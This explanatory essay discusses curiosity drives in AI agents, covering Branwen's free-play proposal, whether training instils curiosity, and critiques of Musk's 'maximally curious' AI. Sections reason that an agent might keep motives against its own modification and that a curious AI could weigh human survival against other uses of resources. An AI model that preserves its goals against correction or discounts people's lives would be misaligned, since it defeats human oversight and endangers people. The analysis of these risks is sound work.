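Branwen's proposal in *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* qualifies his view that robots need no play. Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's cube, starts each attempt already holding the cube, and dropping it ends the attempt with a heavy penalty. Dactyl might learn a lot about its current body by stretching and shaking for a few seconds, but the penalty discourages this. Branwen suggests setting every reward to zero for a short period at the start of each attempt, perhaps ten seconds of a five-minute football match. Training would then strengthen any behaviour from that period that helped the agent later. He compares this to childhood, when a young animal can practise hunting without going hungry because its parents feed it.

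So even copied networks might benefit from something like play if their bodies and surroundings differ. Branwen expects useless actions in the free period to become rarer for lack of reinforcement. But under the policy-gradient rule, updates to an action that doesn't affect later reward average out to zero. If the free period were longer than the agent needed, useless exploration could persist there because it wouldn't reduce reward. Branwen knew of nobody who had tried the method when he wrote, so it isn't clear whether such a habit would form or carry over into the rewarded part of the task.

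### How does the agent get there?

A commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligent agent could produce curious behaviour through planning, but asks, "how do you get there?" The commenter argues that an agent that is still learning can't estimate the value of information well, because it doesn't yet know what the information would let it do. A drive towards novelty gives it something to learn from in the meantime and lets it improve through self-directed play. The commenter therefore expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers make a considerable effort to avoid them.

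This is the robot cook's chicken-and-egg problem, which agents trained on task reward alone failed to solve in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Schmidhuber, who would build curiosity in to save learners time, agrees. He gives curiosity a much larger place in intelligence than Soares does, tracing science, art, music and jokes to the pleasure of finding a shorter description of what one already knows. That gives designers a reason to include a curiosity reward, but it doesn't show that an agent would develop one without them.

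Others expect developers to build curiosity into the reward of future agents because they think training in complicated worlds will fail without it. Some add that developers might be able to turn the curiosity off later, once the agent understands enough to seek information because it helps achieve its goals.

Language models are the main counterexample to the idea that a highly capable agent needs curiosity. Branwen points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, did very well although nobody had built a curiosity drive into its architecture. Pretraining on text gives a model knowledge that a curious beginner would have had to gather for itself. But curious people gathered that knowledge first, so GPT-4 shows that an agent can benefit from the curiosity of others. It is weaker evidence about how an agent could learn about a world that nobody had described.

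This reply is compatible with Soares's argument, which is about what a finished reasoner needs, while the reply is about how training produces one. A drive could be very useful while an agent is learning and unnecessary once it has become a planner. Soares and the commenter disagree in practice only if the drive survives that transition.

Another argument, based on psychology, is that curiosity is a sign of general intelligence. In experiments that Edward Tolman described in 1948, rats explored a maze without reward. Once food was placed in it, they soon ran it as well as rats that had always found food there. Later research found that payment can weaken people's interest in puzzles they had enjoyed, and that people seek autonomy, competence and close relationships for their own sake. According to this argument, if humans value such internal rewards at least as much as external ones, an AI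 that began to do the same might be approaching general intelligence.

But the evidence comes from animals with a shared evolutionary history, so it can't show that every way of developing general intelligence produces the same motives. A preference for internal rewards would also be a poor sign of generality. Burda and colleagues' agents explored Montezuma's Revenge for a novelty bonus alone, but they could only play that game.

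### Would the agent keep a drive it already had?

The supplement suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it could. Any agent has limited resources, whatever its goals, and a drive that leads it to work on useless puzzles wastes some of them.

The titanium-cube example supports the opposite conclusion if the agent values novelty for its own sake. That AI refused happiness because it judged the change by its present goals. An agent whose present goals include novelty would likewise count the loss of novelty against removing its curiosity. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort, each of which can make one cube, and its curiosity uses ten of them on exploration that turns up nothing useful. If the agent values only cubes, removing the drive raises its score from 90 to 100. If it also values each unit of exploration as much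 as two cubes, it scores 90 + 20 = 110 with the drive and 100 without it, so it should keep the drive.

The supplement allows for this, since it expects agents to choose efficiency only if they have no other preference for doing things in an emotional way. Whether an agent would keep the drive depends largely on whether it is one of the goals the agent uses to judge its plans or an impulse that interferes with them. People have both kinds of drive. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to lose the craving, while few people who love mathematics would take a pill to stop loving it. An agent with a stray habit of opening every file might gladly remove the habit.

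Even an agent that learned its curiosity was left over from training could want to keep it. A commenter on Soares's post makes a similar point about himself. He would not be content to die if he had a million children, even though his fear of death evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

All this assumes that the agent can inspect and change its own motives. An agent that can't edit its weights might still work around an impulse by planning for it, as people do when they leave their phones in another room. More training could remove the drive regardless of what the agent thought of it, but would do little to correct a preference that barely reduces reward. The supplement's prediction seems most plausible for impulses that interfere with the other goals of an agent that can modify itself, and least plausible for a mild preference that the agent endorses.

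### Would a curious AI value people?

When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking", according to Fortune (2023). A later Fortune article (2023) quotes his reason: "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

For the plan to work, developers would first have to reliably make curiosity one of the AI's final goals. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a reply to someone who had repeated Musk's argument, contrasts people who value truth for its uses with a child who loves dinosaurs and learns about them for no further purpose. An AI that sought truth only for its uses would treat people according to some other goal, so its curiosity would not protect them. The reply describes the proposal as harmful as well as unhelpful.

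Even an AI with the child's kind of interest would have to find people more interesting than any other use of the same resources. Musk compares humanity with its absence, but the AI could compare it with billions of simulated societies, or with experiments that need the Earth's materials. Soares briefly makes this objection, saying that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Most curiosity rewards that researchers have built also fade as the agent learns to predict something, so an AI might lose interest in people once it understood them.

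An agent can be interested in something without being kind to it. Biologists, for example, find mice fascinating and dissect them. Critics of the plan imagine an AI torn between rescuing a man from a burning house and staying to see what he does. An AI that cared about the man but had no curiosity drive would still look for the exits, because finding them would help save him.

A better argument for restraint is that extinction can't be undone. People keep producing new ideas, languages and conflicts, so an AI that is unsure what it might later want to learn from them has a reason not to wipe them out. But keeping a small population under observation would be enough for that purpose, and any urgent use for the land would easily outweigh it.

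Yudkowsky thinks a shared taste for novelty would matter. He expects that if aliens valued a steady stream of new insights as humans do, the two civilisations would find each other worth visiting. But this taste is only one of three qualities he lists, along with sympathy, and he thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future.
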